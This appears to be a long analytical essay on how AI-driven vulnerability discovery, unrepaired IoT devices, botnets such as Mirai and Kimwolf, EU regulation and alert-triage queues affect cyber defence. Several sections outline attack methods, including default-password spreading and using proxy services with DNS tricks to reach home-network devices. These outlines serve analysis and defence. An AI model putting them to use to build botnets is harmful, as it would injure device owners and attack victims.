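In 2025, Qualys's customers closed 64 million instances of flaws before CISA added those flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities, 30% more than in 2024. But the total number of instances grew faster, so the share closed in advance fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

### Found but not fixed

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, shows how much faster flaws can be found than fixed. It gives companies and open-source projects access to the Mythos model so they can search important software for flaws. Anthropic also reports some flaws to open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of its findings. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity counted 37,966 findings in the ledger, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000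 findings and only 15 fixes.

These figures make the gap look larger than it is. Anthropic has reported only some of the flaws in the ledger to maintainers, the people who look after these projects, and they can't fix flaws they don't know about. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) lists 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported but not marked as fixed. On that basis, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them, compared with 0.6% of all findings. The ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products (KIberblick, *Glasswing*, 2026).

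By the end of November, Anthropic had confirmed patches for 629 of 5,087 flaws, or 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Either repairs sped up sharply within a month or the ledger had been out of date. The other 88% had no confirmed patch, and a patch still has to reach the machines that need it.

The people who write the fixes also have to spend time on reports. VulnCheck found 1,654 duplicates in the ledger, and the curl project had rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they did not describe vulnerabilities. CIS blames excess reports for the closure of bug-reporting programmes, including curl's.

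### Whether finding more flaws helps

A newly found flaw protects nobody until somebody acts on it. Whether it is better to find and patch it than to leave it alone depends on what attackers would have done otherwise. Suppose that, if nobody reports a flaw, attackers find it themselves with probability *r* and use it for *D* days before defenders notice. If somebody reports it and the maker releases a patch, attackers use it with probability *x* against machines that stay unpatched for *W* days on average. Reporting then reduces the expected time under attack if

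*rD* > *xW*.

With *x* at 1.4%, *W* at 43 days and *D* at a year, reporting helps if there is at least a 0.16% chance, or about one in 600, that attackers would have found the flaw themselves. If AI lets attackers turn one patch in ten into an attack, the threshold rises to 1.2%, or about one in 85. Even this threshold is easy to meet when attackers have similar tools for finding flaws. The formula somewhat overstates the benefit of reporting because it counts only days of exposure. Attackers can use a published flaw against everybody, but they often save a secret one for a few valuable targets.

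The calculation also leaves out the time between finding a flaw and releasing the patch. During that time, a leak of the list of unfixed flaws would expose all of them to attackers at once. The PHP flaws leaked before their patch was ready. If attackers have a chance *g* of learning about a reported flaw early and could then use it for *V* days, reporting adds *gV* days of exposure on average, which its benefits must offset. With *V* at 90 days and *g* at 1%, this adds 0.9 days, more than the 0.6 days from slow patching in the first example.

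Defenders can sometimes protect themselves during this period without a patch. PaperCut's customers could take their servers off the public internet, and a firewall can block a known type of request. But defenders can do this only if someone tells them enough about the flaw, and the same information helps attackers.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reduces the time before the company publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, explains that the new deadlines start in 2027 and are shorter because AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw. If a software maker can patch a serious flaw within 30 days, attackers have two months less to find it themselves. If the maker misses the deadline, the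 flaw becomes public while every copy of the software is still vulnerable.

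## Connected devices that nobody repairs

A deadline for publishing flaws helps only if somebody installs the patch, and many connected devices have nobody to do that. Suppose the dental practice buys a $60 streaming box for its waiting-room television. The IT contractor watches the booking server and doesn't know the box exists. Its maker releases a new model every year and no longer updates this one. If an attacker takes over the box, the films keep playing, so nobody at the practice has a reason to investigate.

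The premise that repair capacity grows more slowly than the number of endpoints looks strongest for devices like this one, where that capacity is close to zero.

### Why nobody makes the repair

A connected device can be repaired only if its maker still writes patches and the device can receive them. In 2020 the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE examined 127 home router models from seven brands and found that 46 of them, or 36%, had received no security update in the past year. In 2024 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission checked the web pages of 184 connected products and found that 163 of the pages did not list how long the maker would provide updates. Both studies counted products rather than devices in people's homes. The share without updates is probably higher in homes, because people keep using routers long after the makers have stopped updating them.

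Owners rarely notice when a device is infected. According to Krebs on Security (2026), Brian Krebs's news site, finding an infected device at home requires recording and interpreting all the network's traffic, which few people can do.

Owners also have little to gain from repairing a device, because most of the harm from an insecure one falls on other people, which economists call an externality. Suppose, with invented figures, that five years of updates would cost the maker $3 per device, and that a device without them does an average of $5 of damage to other people. The updates would cost less than the damage, but a maker who charged $63 to cover them would lose customers to a rival who charged $60, since buyers can't see the difference.

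Without repairs, an infection can last until the owner throws the device away. In the earlier example, where attackers enter 0.1% of devices a year, a 30-day repair time meant that 0.008% of devices were compromised at any given time. If infections last five years instead, the share is 0.5%, about sixty times as high. As with any long but constant delay, the share is large but does not keep growing.

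### Mirai

In 2016, attackers built the Mirai botnet from neglected cameras, video recorders and routers. Infected devices probed random internet addresses for others that accepted remote logins, then tried about 60 common factory-set combinations of username and password. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) reports that Mirai took over nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and held about 600,000 at its peak.

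The operators of the Mirai botnet used it for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines send a target more traffic than it can handle. One attack in September 2016 sent 623 gigabits per second to the website of security journalist Brian Krebs.

Mirai stayed only in a device's working memory, so restarting the device removed it. But the device still had the same password, so another infected device could soon find it and infect it again. If an owner restarts a camera once a month and Mirai returns an hour later, attackers control the camera 99.9% of the time.

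One of Mirai's creators published its code that autumn, and criminals have built on it ever since. The basic method still works ten years later, and attackers who can use old flaws have little need to rush to exploit new ones. *FlyLegit botnet hijacks Linux and IoT devices for DDoS* (IntelFusions, 2026) describes a botnet that had about 2,000 active devices in mainland China in September 2026. It spreads through weak passwords and known flaws, including one in a router from 2018. Evooo1Bot, which reuses Mirai's attack code, appeared in July 2026. Its operators use at least ten known flaws, the oldest from 2007, according to a report by the security company Fortinet, reprinted in *エッジデバイスを悪用し被害者を永続的なプロキシに変えるLinuxボットネット「Evooo1Bot」* (ASCII.jp, 2026).

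### Kimwolf

The largest DDoS attack recorded in 2025 reached 31.4 terabits per second, nearly six times the 2024 record. Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* links the attack to the Aisuru botnet and gives an estimate of one to four million devices for Aisuru and its successor, Kimwolf.

Kimwolf's operators used residential proxy services to reach devices behind home routers, which normally block connections from outside. These services rent out household internet connections to customers who want their traffic to look as if it comes from an ordinary home. Some TV boxes and phone apps include software that adds the device to such a service, often without the owner's knowledge. The proxy services refused requests for addresses inside the home network but didn't check where a domain name led, so the operators set up domain names that pointed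 to internal addresses. This let them contact other devices in the same home.

Many of the TV boxes they found had left the factory with Android Debug Bridge switched on. On these boxes, this maintenance tool gives anyone on the same network full control without a password. Synthient, a startup that tracks proxy services, analysed exposed devices in the network of IPIDEA, the largest such service. More than two-thirds were Android devices that an attacker could take over without logging in.

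By January 2026, Synthient was seeing over two million devices infected by the Kimwolf botnet. A researcher at the network company Lumen told CyberScoop that no other botnet had been able to reach these devices before. Kimwolf therefore grew because its operators had found a new way to reach existing devices, which would have worked even without new TV box sales that year.

Defenders first targeted the servers that the operators used to send commands. Starting in October 2025, Lumen blocked traffic to more than 550 servers used by Aisuru and Kimwolf, according to The Hacker News (2026). But after one takedown, Synthient's founder, Benjamin Brundage, saw Kimwolf grow from almost nothing back to two million devices in a couple of days. At that speed, even a complete takedown every three months would suppress a botnet only about 2% of the time. Unit 42 found that the developers also changed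 the malware in response to the takedown attempts of December 2025.

Closing the route through the proxy services worked better and required nothing of the devices' owners. Brundage warned 11 providers in mid-December, and IPIDEA reported within about a week that it had blocked access to internal addresses. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that dozens of providers eventually made such fixes, which helped break Kimwolf into much smaller botnets whose attacks network operators could handle more easily. But the TV boxes remained as vulnerable as before, and other botnets soon copied Kimwolf's method and competed for the same devices (Krebs on Security, 2026).

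### After the takedown of March 2026

On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) reports that the four had hijacked more than three million devices. Investigators seized domains and servers, which cut communication between the operators and the devices but didn't repair the devices.

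One day earlier, Nokia researchers had described another botnet descended from Mirai. It had infected tens of thousands of Android TV devices and was removing rival malware from them, according to FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* (2026). When several botnets compete for the same devices, taking down one frees its devices for the others.

It is hard to tell how much the March operation reduced attacks. Cloudflare, which shields websites from DDoS attacks, blocked 130 attacks above one terabit per second in the first quarter of 2026 and 805 in the second, just after the takedown (Cloudflare, 2026). The number fell to 251 in the third quarter, a drop that Cloudflare (2026) tentatively attributes to the takedown.

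The takedown doesn't explain why the number first rose sixfold. In the second quarter, many attackers switched to reflection, in which they send small requests to badly configured servers, giving the victim's address as the return address, and the servers send much larger replies to the victim. Use of one reflection method, CLDAP, grew almost sevenfold that quarter and nearly disappeared in the third. This fits the timing of the largest attacks at least as well as the takedown does. Traffic from Mirai-type botnets peaked in August, five months after the takedown, at 57 petabytes, about a fifth of all the network-layer attack traffic Cloudflare blocked that quarter.

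Machines disconnected from a botnet can also stay infected for a very long time. *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026) reports that in August 2026, authorities and the security company CrowdStrike cut off more than 15,000 computers from Sality, a botnet active since at least 2003. Computers generally get more attention than TV boxes.

### Devices infected by their maker

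Some devices are under attackers' control from the day their owners switch them on. In July 2025 Google sued the operators of BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than 10 million uncertified Android devices, many of which came with malware preinstalled. In November 2026 it took action against XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes. Google concluded that Videostrong, a Chinese manufacturer, had infected the boxes itself and sold access to criminals.

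Krebs on Security reports that the XCPE takedown will probably also cut off more than 10 million other devices, including karaoke machines and healthcare devices. This estimate was made on the day of the announcement, so it doesn't show how long the effect will last.

The XCPE boxes could receive new software remotely, an ability that unsupported routers lack, but Videostrong used it to install its customers' malware. Even a working update channel protects owners only if the company controlling it wants to protect them.

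Videostrong's customers included fraudsters and proxy services. GreedyRat, another botnet of TV boxes, also earns money by selling its victims' bandwidth, and researchers estimate that more than 100,000 of its devices are active each day, according to The Hacker News' *GreedyRat Botnet Turns Hijacked Android TV Boxes Into Cash via Legitimate* (2026). This trade weakens the argument that attackers struggle to make money from access, because they can rent out the owner's internet connection even though a TV box holds little worth stealing.

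### Whether the compromised share has risen

In 2016 the research firm Gartner put the number of connected devices, excluding phones and computers, at 6.4 billion. The estimates for the end of 2025 were about 21 billion, or 3.3 times as many. The botnets compare as follows:

| Botnets | Infected devices | Share of all connected devices |
|---|---|---|
| Mirai, 2016 | 0.6 million | 0.009% |
| Mirai and Bashlite, 2016 | up to 1.6 million | up to 0.025% |
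| Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, March 2026 | over 3 million | 0.014% |
| BadBox 2.0, 2025 | over 10 million | 0.05% |
| XCPE and devices linked to it, November 2026 | over 11 million | 0.05% |

Whether the share has risen depends on which rows one compares. It rose by half if Mirai alone is compared with the four botnets of March 2026. But it fell if Mirai is combined with Bashlite, an older family of botnets that the network company Level 3 estimated in 2016 had up to a million devices. The figures for pre-infected boxes suggest a large increase, but part of it may come from better counting, because researchers paid these boxes much less attention in 2016.

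The counts are also uncertain. The Chinese security firm XLab saw 2.7 million internet addresses linked to Kimwolf, but it estimated the number of devices at 1.8 million or more because a home's address changes over time. Many devices probably belong to several botnets at once, so adding up the rows would count them more than once.

These figures don't show that growth in the number of devices has increased the share that is compromised, and each known botnet holds at most about one in 2,000 devices. That low share is only partly reassuring, because botnet operators compete for the same TV boxes, which suggests that attackers already hold many of the devices they can easily reach. If so, the number they hold depends mainly on how many vulnerable devices makers sell and whether attackers find a new way to reach them, as Kimwolf's operators did.

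Attacks have grown much faster than botnets or the number of devices. The record attack, at 31.4 terabits per second, was 50 times as large as the 2016 attack on Krebs's site. Faster home connections probably explain part of this growth, since they let each device send more traffic. Cloudflare's network has a capacity of 500 terabits per second, about 16 times the record, and blocks attacks automatically. Its customers can therefore withstand attacks from devices that nobody has repaired, but a hospital without such protection may go offline in an attack far smaller than the record.

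### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force in December 2024, makes manufacturers responsible for repairs. It covers most hardware and software that can connect to a network. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes it as a law about process, because no manufacturer can promise software without flaws.

Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report any flaw in their products that they know attackers are using. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available.

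From 11 December 2027, makers must also assess a product's risks before selling it, ship it with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, and fix flaws without delay throughout a support period. That period must normally last at least five years, and makers must state when it ends. Security updates must be free. Fines for the most serious violations can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

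In the TV box example, every maker would now have to spend the $3 on updates, so none could undercut the others by skipping them. Buyers would pay up to $3 more, and strangers would avoid up to $5 of damage. The cost of repair would move from the victims of attacks to the device's makers and buyers.

The act will do little about devices already in use. Its reporting duty covers older products, but its design and update duties apply to products sold before December 2027 only if the maker substantially modifies them after that. The act also applies only to products on the EU market, while Synthient found Kimwolf concentrated in Vietnam, Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United States. Makers may find it cheaper to sell one secure version everywhere, but they don't have to. A maker that infects its own products won't comply voluntarily, so European authorities would have to catch it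 and get its devices off the market.

### Whether one check is enough

Mayoral-Vilches argues that AI agents have made the act outdated before it fully applies. Makers have to show that a product conforms when they put it on the market, and again only if they substantially modify it. A camera might have no known exploitable flaw on that day, and an AI agent might find one a week later for about $100. Because the camera hasn't changed, its certificate remains valid even though attackers can now break in. Mayoral-Vilches adds that updates can't keep up, citing Zero Day Clock data showing that the median time to exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025.

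The proposed remedy is continuous certification, in which AI agents keep testing and defending a product after its sale. In one experiment, an attacking agent achieved 79% of its objectives against an undefended humanoid robot and 14% when an AI defender protected it. For a robotic lawn mower, the figures were 75% and 8%. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which sells this defender and ran the controlled tests itself.

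The criticism overstates how much the act relies on the certificate, because makers must also find and fix flaws throughout the support period. They could use AI agents to do this without any change in the law. Mayoral-Vilches also acknowledges that the Zero Day Clock data includes only flaws that attackers exploited, which are under 1% of recent flaws, and that most of the decline came before capable AI agents existed.

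Inspecting a device once, when it goes on sale, would catch much of what attackers rely on. Kimwolf's operators needed a maintenance tool that the maker had left switched on, and Mirai's operators needed factory passwords. An inspector could have found both at that point without predicting anything about AI.

The criticism is stronger for flaws found after support ends. Suppose makers support a TV box for five years and owners keep it for eight. If sales are steady, makers no longer have to repair three in eight of the boxes in use, while AI makes the remaining flaws in those boxes easier to find.

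## Detecting an intrusion and containing it in time

The premises about speed and capacity also apply after a break-in, but defenders then have minutes or hours to contain the intruder, compared with days to patch a vulnerability.

### Fifty-eight hours at Capita

In March 2023 an intruder got into Capita, a British outsourcing company that administers pensions, among other things. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), later reconstructed the attack. These times come from ICO's *Capita plc and CPSL monetary penalty notice*:

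| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March, 07:52 | An employee's laptop downloads a malicious file |
| 22 March, 08:00 | Monitoring software raises a high-priority alert |
| 22 March, 12:21 | The intruder logs in with a domain administrator account |
| 23 March, 13:06 | Monitoring software detects malware decrypting saved passwords |
| 24 March, 18:07 | Capita quarantines the laptop |
| 29 March, 17:26 | The intruder starts copying data |
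| 31 March, 00:22 | The intruder starts deploying ransomware |

Capita detected an intruder on one of its laptops in eight minutes but took another 58 hours to contain the laptop. By then the intruder had a domain administrator account, which gives control over much of a company's Windows network, and no longer needed the laptop. The intruder stole data on 6.6 million people, and Capita paid a £14 million fine, according to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025).

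Capita's monitoring software apparently stopped the malicious file automatically, but only after the file had downloaded two other programs that gave the intruder a foothold. Capita gave the ICO conflicting accounts of what happened next. In one of them, the security operations centre couldn't disconnect the laptop itself and raised a ticket to have it removed. It is therefore unclear how much of the 58 hours was spent waiting for an analyst to look at the alert and how much was spent waiting for someone who could disconnect the laptop.

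Capita's target was to respond to 95% of such alerts within an hour. A response within an hour would have been fast enough against this intruder, who took four and a half hours to get the administrator account. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports in *UK's ICO Issues a £14 Million Fine for Poor Data Security* that the ICO believed isolating the laptop within four hours would probably have prevented the theft and the ransomware. The firm also reports that often only one analyst was on shift.

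Capita blamed an unusually high number of alerts, and high-priority alerts had doubled that month compared with the previous six months. But Capita had met its one-hour target for fewer than 30% of high-priority alerts since November, and its worst month was January, when there were fewer alerts. Its capacity had been too small for months, so this case is poor evidence that a growing number of attacks overwhelmed a team that used to cope.

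### The queue

An alert can wait a long time even if the team has enough staff on average. *SherAgent* (2026) reports that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate one high-severity alert. Suppose a single analyst takes 15 minutes on average and can therefore handle four an hour. If alerts arrive at random and some take much longer than others, queueing theory gives the average time from an alert's arrival to the end of its investigation as

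1/(4 − *r*) hours,

where *r* is the number of alerts arriving per hour. With two alerts an hour, the analyst is idle half the time, yet an alert still takes 30 minutes on average. With three an hour it takes an hour, and with 3.8 it takes five hours. Above four, the queue grows without limit.

A related formula, for analysts who share one queue, gives a reason to doubt that scale must hurt defenders. If ten analysts share 38 alerts an hour, each has as much work as the single analyst with 3.8, but the average time falls from five hours to about 40 minutes because one long investigation no longer holds up every alert behind it. Large security teams, and companies that monitor many customers, can therefore respond faster than small teams at the same cost per alert. A dental practice gets this benefit only if it buys monitoring from such a company.

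### How long intruders stay hidden

Dwell time is the number of days between an intruder's entry and the first detection. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) reports a median of 14 days for investigations in 2025, up from 11 days in 2024. The organisation found the first evidence itself in 52% of cases, learned of the intrusion from the attackers in 14%, and heard from another outside party in 34%. In ransomware cases, victims learned of the intrusion from the attackers 44% of the time.

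The mix of intruders changed, so the increase doesn't show that defenders got worse at finding the same kind of intruder. Espionage groups, which try to stay hidden, made up 16% of the attacker groups Mandiant observed in 2025, up from 8% the year before. Their median dwell time was 122 days. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that attackers install on network appliances that can't run ordinary monitoring software, averaged 393 days. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time they detect such an intruder, they can no longer find out how it got in.

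Mandiant's sample consists of intrusions serious enough for someone to hire Mandiant. Companies whose own staff stop an intruder in ten minutes seldom do, so the sample makes typical dwell times look longer than they are. It also omits undiscovered intrusions, which makes dwell times look shorter. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives IBM's much larger figures of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it. These are averages, so a few very long cases can raise them considerably, and they cover only organisations that suffered a data breach.

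Dwell time also measures only detection. By this standard Capita did extremely well, at eight minutes.

### How quickly intruders move on

Breakout time is a better measure of how long defenders have to respond. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and described this as 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in another intrusion the attacker began copying data within four minutes of getting in.

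On these figures, an investigation of 10 to 20 minutes leaves only 9 to 19 minutes for the alert to wait in the queue and for defenders to decide on a response and contain the intruder. The ICO found that 16 other security services promised to respond to alerts like Capita's within times ranging from 15 minutes to four hours. The average was 68 minutes, more than twice CrowdStrike's average breakout time, and responding to an alert doesn't necessarily mean containing the intruder.

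CrowdStrike sees mainly its own customers' networks, and it sells software and services for stopping intruders quickly. An intruder whom defenders stop on the first machine never breaks out, so the average breakout time leaves out the defenders' clearest successes. It also covers only criminals, while spies may wait for weeks on purpose.

Some thefts don't involve a breakout. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a criminal group that phones employees and talks them into giving up access. The group went from taking over an account to stealing data from online business software in under five minutes, without moving to a second machine or gaining higher privileges.

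Criminals have also become faster at passing access to one another. Some groups specialise in breaking into networks and leave ransomware to others. Kutscher reports that the median time between the first group's break-in and a second group gaining access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection. Mandiant therefore advises defenders to treat routine malware alerts as urgent. The advice makes sense for a single alert, but following it puts more alerts at the front of the queue, and most of them will be false.

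### A thousand false alerts for every true one

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Stefan Axelsson, then at Chalmers University of Technology, used Bayes' theorem to explain why false alerts are so hard to avoid. Herley later used the theorem for criminals looking for profitable victims. In intrusion detection, the rare cases are events that belong to an intrusion, and the base rate is their share of all events. When the base rate is very low, even a detector that seldom flags innocent events raises more false alerts than true ones.

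Axelsson imagined a small office network that logs a million records a day, including ten from each of two attempted intrusions. For two-thirds of its alerts to be true, a detector that catches every intrusion can wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 innocent records. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only 2% of its alerts are true. The false alarm rate therefore limits how useful a detector can be. The detection rate has much less effect on the share of true alerts, which falls only from about 66% to 58% if the detector with the lower false alarm rate catches 70% of intrusions instead of all of them.

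Axelsson also expected that staff who see mostly false alerts would learn to ignore the true ones too, even if they had time to check every alert. Burglars reportedly already took advantage of this by getting around alarm systems in the daytime, when guards were used to false alarms.

Laboratory tests can hide the problem. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) gives the example of a test set in which 40% of the samples were attacks. A detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of innocent events would be right in more than 98% of its alerts on that test set, but in only 0.2% of them on Axelsson's office network.

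Suppose that one in a billion actions by AI agents is malicious, and that a detector catches 99% of malicious actions and wrongly flags one innocent action in a million. All three figures are invented, and the detector is far better than Axelsson thought likely. Among a trillion actions, 1,000 are malicious, and the detector catches 990 of them. It also raises about a million false alerts, or roughly 1,000 for each true one.

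If one action in a million triggered a false alert, a trillion agents taking 1,000 actions a day each would produce a billion false alerts daily. At 15 minutes per alert, investigating them would take about 31 million analysts working eight-hour shifts. With 20 billion agents, it would take about 630,000. The trillion agents create fifty times as much work, but the ratio of false to true alerts is the same in both cases because it depends only on the base rate and the quality of the detector.

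How serious that is depends on how the agents are distributed among firms. A firm with 10,000 agents would get ten false alerts a day and a true one about every 100 days, however many agents the rest of the world had. One person can check ten alerts in two and a half hours. The firm would fall behind on alerts if its own agents multiplied and it didn't add security staff.

The ratio can also get worse if innocent activity grows faster than attacks. Axelsson expected this, because faster computers produce more logs. Agents may also look more suspicious than people do. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report Executive Summary* (2026) says AI agents now trigger detection leads (signs of possible intrusion) at 2.5 times the rate people do, but it doesn't give the share that turned out to be attacks.

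### Hutchins on machine speed

Security companies often conclude from this that only AI can keep up with attackers. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, disagreed in *Machine Speed is a lie*, a September 2026 post on his blog, MalwareTech.

Hutchins points out that attackers automated their work long before generative AI. In 1988, the Morris worm infected about a tenth of the internet in under a day. People still do most of the work between compromising the first machine and taking control of the network, but Hutchins thinks a simple script could do it on most networks, and that criminals haven't written one because they already succeed often enough by hand. The average breakout time reported by CrowdStrike was also falling before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

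Hutchins's central argument is that the 29 minutes have to cover everything from the first alert to containment. Analysts often can't disconnect machines or lock accounts without approval from other departments. If containment takes 30 minutes, Hutchins writes, an average human attacker can move faster than the defenders even when an AI system triages alerts in milliseconds. Ransomware gangs already succeed against companies whose software detected them. Hutchins concludes that reactive defence was losing before AI and will keep losing as long as companies rely on it as their main protection.

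Comparing 30 minutes with the average breakout time of 29 is too stark, because attackers vary in speed. Suppose breakout times are exponentially distributed around 29 minutes, so that some intruders take seconds and others hours. If triage takes 20 minutes and containment 30, defenders contain 18% of intruders in time. Instant triage would raise that to 36%, so faster triage does help. Instant containment instead would raise it to 50%, and completing the whole response in one minute would raise it to 97%. Hutchins grants that any gain in speed stops some attacks, provided accuracy doesn't suffer.

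The claim that few attackers use AI is weaker. Kutscher supports it for 2025, when most intrusions that Mandiant investigated still came from ordinary human and organisational failures. But IBM (2026) classed one in four malicious breaches as AI-enabled, 56% more than the year before. Most of these involved deepfake impersonation or AI-enabled malware, which need not shorten breakout. The PaperCut campaign is more direct evidence, since AI agents there took full control of some networks within minutes. None of this makes slow containment adequate, and Hutchins's central argument gets stronger if attackers do adopt AI widely.

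### Disconnecting first

Hutchins still supports some reactive measures. Some alerts are almost never false, such as those for a program copying password data out of a computer's memory. Hutchins wants these alerts to trigger an immediate response that disconnects the machine and locks the account before anybody investigates. Most monitoring products can already do this without AI. A company can reverse a mistaken disconnection, unlike a ransomware attack.

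The base rate determines which alerts should trigger automatic disconnection. Suppose that disconnecting a laptop by mistake costs $200 in lost work, and that doing so during a real intrusion saves $50,000 on average. The second figure is about 1% of the $4.99 million average cost of a breach in IBM's study, because most intrusions would never have become breaches. Automatic disconnection then saves money on average if more than one alert in 250 is true. Alerts for password theft probably exceed that rate easily, but the detector in the agent example does not, since only about one in 1,000 of its alerts is true.

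If disconnecting a server costs $100,000, two in three alerts would have to be true to justify disconnecting it. This is one reason companies hesitate longest before disconnecting their most important machines. An attacker who knows the rule could also trigger it to take a server offline.

### AI that investigates alerts

AI could remove the queue of alerts, because a company that gets a thousand alerts can run a thousand copies of an AI analyst. If the AI makes few enough mistakes, this would undermine the premise that the capacity to detect and repair grows more slowly than the number of endpoints.

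Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested AI on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack on an office network. The AI had to search the logs and decide whether to dismiss each alert or pass it to a human analyst. With each of five common ways of organising its work, the AI missed 40% to 70% of the alerts caused by the attack.

The records of these investigations show why. When a search found nothing, the AI often took this as evidence that the alert was harmless, although it might have searched in the wrong place. Asking the AI to review its own decision made the results worse. One method corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 right ones.

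Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work among several AI agents. One group gathers evidence and commits to a decision. Another agent argues against that decision without seeing the group's reasoning, and a judge agent decides or asks for more evidence. The judge requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on, because nobody may look at a dismissed alert again. This system missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

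For comparison, *SIR-Bench* (2026) estimates that experienced human analysts catch 85–90% of real incidents and correctly reject 70–80% of false alarms. The alerts were different, so the comparison doesn't prove that the AI system is better than people, but its results are at least in the same range.

The base rate matters here too, because attack alerts made up 18% of the test, far more than in normal work. The published results imply that the system wrongly passed on about 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. Suppose a company gets 10,000 alerts a day, of which ten come from an attack. At the same error rates, the system would pass on nearly all ten and about 117 false ones. Analysts would have about 127 alerts to investigate instead of 10,000, though only about one in 13 would come from the attack.

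If those error rates held for the billion false alerts from a trillion agents, the number of analysts needed would fall from 31 million to about 400,000, which is still large but no longer absurd. The AI would also wrongly dismiss about 31,000 of the roughly one million true alerts each day.

The test contains few of the alerts that matter most. Of its 225 attack alerts, 220 came from noisy scanning of websites, and only two from the intruder gaining higher privileges. Other tests are small too. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet classified 89–98% of alerts correctly, but one of the two test sets contained only five real attacks, and each model missed one. Both models are now well behind the best. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that methods have advanced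 faster than their testing in real operations.

CrowdStrike's monitoring service shows that machines can filter alerts on a large scale. It analyses 7 trillion events a day, which yield 14 million leads, and AI helps sort these before people look at the most promising. Customers receive about 36,000 warnings a year, or 100 a day, which is about one for every 140,000 leads. CrowdStrike doesn't report how many intrusions this filtering missed.

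### How many security teams use it

*Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reported in October on a survey by the security company Flashpoint, which found that 25% of security teams actively used AI agents. Another 20% were testing them, 35% were considering them and 20% had no plans. Respondents' worries included agents that are "confidently wrong", and many were wary of letting agents make decisions.

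The figure is higher in IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), a study of 602 breached organisations. Half used AI agents for threat hunting, response and containment, though only 18% used them to look for and manage vulnerabilities. Breaches cost organisations that made extensive use of AI and automation $1.93 million less on average. The law firm Alston & Bird adds that these organisations identified and contained breaches about 65 days faster than those that used neither.

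These differences may be partly due to other things that well-funded companies do. IBM, which sells such tools, studied only organisations that had been breached, so it missed any case in which AI stopped an intruder before they reached the data. Shortening a process that usually takes months by 65 days is also little evidence that AI can stop an intruder within a 29-minute breakout time.

Hutchins adds that the defender's AI has the harder job. An attacker's AI gets immediate feedback on whether a step worked, while a defender's AI has to work out where the intruder is, what they have stolen and whether disconnecting a machine would do more harm than good.

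### The intruder's dilemma

The defender's dilemma reverses once an attacker is inside, because the intruder must go unnoticed at every step while the defender needs to notice only once. Hutchins notes that even an attacker who enters through an unknown flaw lands on machines the defender controls and must do detectable things there to reach anything valuable.

If defenders notice each step with probability *d*, independently of the others, an intruder who needs *k* steps goes unnoticed with probability (1 − *d*)^*k*. With a 10% chance of noticing each step and 20 steps, the intruder goes unnoticed about 12% of the time. A mediocre detector therefore catches most intruders who need many steps, which is also why layers worked so well in Lohn's models.

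Combining alerts from several steps of an attack can also solve part of the base-rate problem. In the agent example, about one alert in 1,000 is true. Suppose an agent under attack almost always sets off a second alert of a different kind within the hour, while only 1% of falsely flagged agents do. Then about one in 11 agents with two alerts is under attack. Mandiant recommends correlating alerts in this way over reviewing them one by one.

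Intruders can avoid the dilemma by taking steps that defenders are unlikely to detect. BRICKSTORM's operators chose appliances without monitoring software, and an intruder with a stolen password may do only what the password's owner would do. In both cases *d* is close to zero for many steps in a row.

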